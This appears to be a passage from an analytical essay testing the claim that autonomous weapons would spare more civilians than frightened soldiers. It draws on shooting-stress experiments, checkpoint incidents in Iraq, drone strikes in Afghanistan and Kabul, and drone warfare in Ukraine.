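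A disabling weapon may also fail more often, and a bomber in a stopped car can still set off the bomb. If the weapon failed against a fifth of the 30 attackers, six attacks would get through, each counted as a loss of 4, bringing the total loss to 31. Under the army's weights, it would have to fail against more than half of the attackers for killing to be the better choice. Soldiers could use such a weapon too, but each failure would then be more likely to kill the person holding it.

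## Evidence from people under threat and from operators out of danger

Arkin and the lawyers who followed him assume that danger makes people shoot too soon. Psychologists have tested this, mostly on police officers. In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans had 36 experienced officers face life-size video suspects, who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. Each officer took the test twice, once with a cannon that fired plastic bullets at their legs when suspects had guns, and once knowing the cannon was off. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter's summary of the experiment, the officers shot about 12% of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18% with it on.

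The officers looked at much the same things in both rounds, so fear doesn't seem to have distracted them. Their mistaken shots came about a tenth of a second sooner than their correct ones, probably before they had taken in whether the suspect was armed. This fits Arkin's account and suggests even a short wait could prevent some mistakes. But removing the danger prevented only about a third of the wrongful shootings. A robot might do better, because officers who know a cannon is off may still shoot quickly out of habit.

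Danger can also make people shoot earlier without changing what they believe. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers shot an approaching attacker sooner when the threat was greater, but their judgments of distance did not change. The soldiers in the checkpoint example behave the same way.

Waiting is dangerous for a person. A study of gaze training for police cadets, also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, cites an experiment in which suspects pointing a gun at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who already had their guns aimed took 380 milliseconds to respond, so an officer who waits for the gun to move may be too late.

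Experiments on soldiers have had mixed results. In *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* (2018), Spangler, Gamble and colleagues had 25 American soldiers shoot at armed figures on screens and spare unarmed ones. The soldiers wrongly fired in 12% of the trials without an armed figure when a mistake brought only a vibration, and in 16% when it brought an electric shock. Shooting an unarmed figure brought a shock just as missing an armed one did, so firing was not a way to avoid shocks. The soldiers seem to have lost some self-control under stress rather than chosen to protect themselves.

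Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, found no such effect among 79 soldiers who had to tell friends from enemies by their camouflage. The soldiers shot 11% or 12% of friends in clear camouflage and 27% to 29% when the two sides' patterns were blended, with no significant difference between the shock and vibration conditions. The shocks caused little stress, so the study is weak evidence that fear is harmless. It is better evidence that unclear targets cause mistakes, which a robot would also make unless it could use the extra time to get a clearer view.

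Two other experiments also point in different directions. Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, used shocks to punish wrong or slow responses to an opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. Under threat of shock, 54 police recruits shot faster and more often fired when they should not have. A group of 22 civilians also shot faster but showed no clear rise in those mistakes. Akinola, in *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, describes police officers who took a computer shooting test after a stressful experience. Those with larger rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, made fewer errors. But the stress came before the test, so the study did not test people who had to shoot while in danger.

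Fear probably does cause some wrongful shootings. In the two experiments that give clear figures for a rise, it increased the error rate by between a third and a half. The effect in war could be larger, since a plastic bullet only hurts, or smaller among soldiers who have grown used to danger. Other factors also make people quick to shoot. In the realistic exercise described in *A Reasonable Officer*, 28% of officers made at least one lethal-force error, most often by shooting a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them. Officers with more training were more likely to shoot someone who held a knife and was threatening self-harm.

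### Checkpoint shootings in Iraq

American troops in Iraq recorded an "escalation of force" incident when they judged an approaching driver to be a possible threat, even if nobody fired. For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Iraq hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints*, reporters went through leaked military logs by hand and found 13,963 such incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys between 2004 and 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but the dead included 681 civilians and 120 insurgents.

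So only about 15% of those killed were insurgents. Under the earlier formula, shooters who judged the odds correctly would fire on a car with a 15% chance of being hostile only if they considered an attack nearly six times as bad as killing a civilian, compared with four times in the example. The comparison is rough, because the 15% is a share of the people killed, not of the cars fired on, and a whole family can die in one car. The soldiers may also have overestimated the danger. A military intelligence source quoted by Reuters said there were about 4,000 incidents in 2005, with a real threat in fewer than 2% of them (Macdonald, 2006). Reuters could not confirm the total.

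Some of the threats were real. In Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006), Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-highest American commander in Iraq, described a gunner near Fallujah who fired on a car that turned out to be full of explosives. Chiarelli said many people would have died if the gunner had waited. But he also wanted soldiers to count the people in a car, because suicide bombers almost always drove alone. More than 70% of the incidents over eight weeks in early 2006 happened in daylight, when soldiers should often have been able to do this. A robot that let cars come closer could make the same check, though it would become less useful if bombers started bringing passengers.

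American commanders reduced the shootings without taking soldiers out of danger. They investigated serious cases, trained troops and gave them lasers to attract drivers' attention. Macdonald reported that, by the military's count, civilian deaths fell from seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and about one by June. The official figures were probably too low. According to Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*, the leaked reports show 567 civilians killed or wounded over a year for which the army had given 429, and they cast doubt on the fall to one death a week. If even part of the fall was real, better procedures can save many of the people whom Arkin wanted robots to save. Some of these procedures, such as using a laser or placing a barrier far up the road, work for the reason he gave, which is that they give a soldier more time.

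The incident reports also suggest causes other than fear. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* summarises Thomas Gregory's study of 154 declassified reports, in which soldiers saw hostile intent in ordinary acts such as driving too fast or drifting into the wrong lane. Gregory argued that both feelings and racial assumptions shaped these judgements. A robot without those feelings could still learn the assumptions if engineers trained it on the soldiers' past decisions.

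### Fear that stops people shooting, and compassion

S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15% of American infantrymen fired at the enemy suggests that most soldiers in danger shoot too little, rather than too readily. But in 1988 Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. The figure is therefore weak evidence for or against Arkin's argument.

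Still, people in danger do sometimes hold back. The gaze-training study cites research on Norwegian police, who in real confrontations tended not to shoot until a threat had become an attack. Hashemi and colleagues found that threat first made people freeze, with a slower heartbeat and less movement, and then made them shoot faster, so the same person can show both reactions within seconds.

If fear keeps some soldiers from firing, a robot without fear will sometimes fire when they would not. It may wait longer than a soldier to identify a target and then kill much more reliably. Some of the people whom only the robot would shoot are lawful targets, and others are civilians it has misidentified with high confidence.

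Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, has argued since 2012 that a machine without emotions also lacks compassion, which can stop soldiers from killing. The usual reply is that the machine also lacks hatred, and the Surgeon General's survey linked anger to mistreatment of noncombatants. No study has counted how often compassion saves people in war and how often anger kills them.

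Anger and compassion often matter in different situations, though. A rule against shooting civilians already forbids what an angry soldier does to them, and a robot that followed it would not need compassion to spare them. Compassion makes a difference where the law allows the killing, for example when a soldier could shoot a frightened fourteen-year-old who is carrying a rifle but lets him go. Designers could write a rule for that case only if they anticipated it.

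### Remote operators have no need to shoot first either

A person controlling a weapon from a distance can feel compassion without fearing for their own life. Olsthoorn and Royakkers write in *Risks and Robots* that uncrewed systems, including those with human operators, can hold fire at a checkpoint because they have no instinct of self-preservation. On this view, the benefit Arkin claims comes from having no one aboard, so an army could get it by giving a soldier a remotely operated gun, much like the remotely piloted aircraft in the American paper.

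Like an autonomous robot, a remotely operated gun has no need to protect itself, which is a serious objection to using Arkin's argument in favour of autonomy. An autonomous robot may still do better where the connection fails or there are too few operators, and it may identify targets better, but these advantages don't come from its lack of self-preservation.

Olsthoorn and Royakkers also warn that distance can make killing easier. They quote an operator in Qatar who compared his work to a video game, and worry that abstract images on a screen could make people seem less than human. But operators can also suffer from what they see and from going home to their families after a day of killing. In terms of the checkpoint example, distance lowers *L*, the loss from an attack, but it may also lower *C*, the weight the shooter gives a civilian's life.

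Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that being out of danger does not by itself prevent mistakes. In a 2018 report published by CNA, an American research organisation, the analyst Larry Lewis drew on his earlier studies of operations there. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted. Most of the others came from attacks on real military targets that also hit civilians nearby. Holding fire until the target's identity is clear could therefore prevent at most about half of these casualties, unless a robot also used the time to look for bystanders.

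One of the report's cases fits Arkin's argument well. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province had been attacked every day for a week and expected another attack. They saw figures who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. Their commander approved an attack in self-defence. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four. A robot at the post could have waited to see whether anyone opened fire.

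In another case, an attack went wrong even though the drone crew was far from danger and had plenty of time. In February 2010, a Predator crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, while American troops on the ground expected an attack. The vehicles changed direction several times and moved to about 12 kilometres from the troops. Analysts watching the video told the crew that there were children, but this information never reached the troops who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The helicopter pilots, who were flying over the scene, stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear.

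Waiting had produced the evidence that should have prevented the attack, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. Software on a single robot might avoid this failure, but it could recur if the robot depended on reports from other machines or distant analysts.

Lewis had also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents. According to the CNA report, the causes were a complex chain of command, poor sharing of information and the belief that such a precise weapon needed less careful procedures. The result applies only to that period and those operations. It is also a poor test of whether danger causes mistakes, because the crews of high-flying aircraft faced little danger. But it does rule out the claim that taking people out of the aircraft is enough to protect civilians. An army that assumed autonomous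 weapons needed less careful procedures could make the same mistake.

Changes in procedure helped in Afghanistan, as they had in Iraq. From 2009 the international force studied normal civilian activity before operations and put snipers in place early, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties from its operations fell over time, with no apparent increase in casualties among its own troops. At least some of the conflict between protecting civilians and protecting soldiers, which Arkin wanted robots to resolve, was therefore avoidable.

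### Safe operators who protect others

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, the US military followed a white Toyota through the city by drone for about eight hours. Officers believed it carried a bomb meant for the airport. The missile they ordered killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch.

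The drone's operators were in no danger, but they thought that many people at the airport were. Their *L* was therefore very high, as it is for a robot with soldiers behind it. An autonomous weapon protecting the same airport would have had the same reason to shoot. Better software might have avoided the confirmation bias, which resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hoped robots would escape, but this case can't show whether it would have.

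An American Patriot air-defence system made a similar mistake in Iraq in April 2003. According to the CNA report, it mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile heading for the area it was protecting. The operator switched the system to its operating mode without checking the available information, and a few seconds later it fired automatically and killed the pilot. Like Arkin's robot, the Patriot had no fear for its own survival. But an incoming missile leaves almost no time to decide, and waiting for certainty could have killed the people below. Air defence is therefore one of the jobs where Arkin's argument helps least, even though it is among the easier jobs for an autonomous weapon because few civilians are involved.

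### Deliberate attacks and surrenders in Ukraine

In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had used drones to attack civilians in and around Kherson, killing nearly 150 people since the previous July. It called the killings crimes against humanity. The operators pursued their victims from a safe distance and could see them on live video, so neither fear nor poor visibility explains the attacks.

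These attacks show what can happen when an army does not want to spare civilians. A commander who wanted to kill a woman at a bus stop would either not install Arkin's ethical governor or change its rules. We cannot learn from these attacks how often a careful operator makes mistakes.

Reports from elsewhere in the same war are more encouraging. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. By its account, the Russians held up a cardboard sign as a robot approached their shelter, and drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. Other reports of surrenders to ground robots have followed.

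The operators could risk letting armed men come out because no one was aboard the robot. This is good support for the idea that a shooter who is not in danger can accept a surrender more easily, but humans, not the robot, read the sign and decided to hold fire. It is also impossible to say how often this works, because a brigade has little reason to publicise surrenders that its operators missed or ignored.
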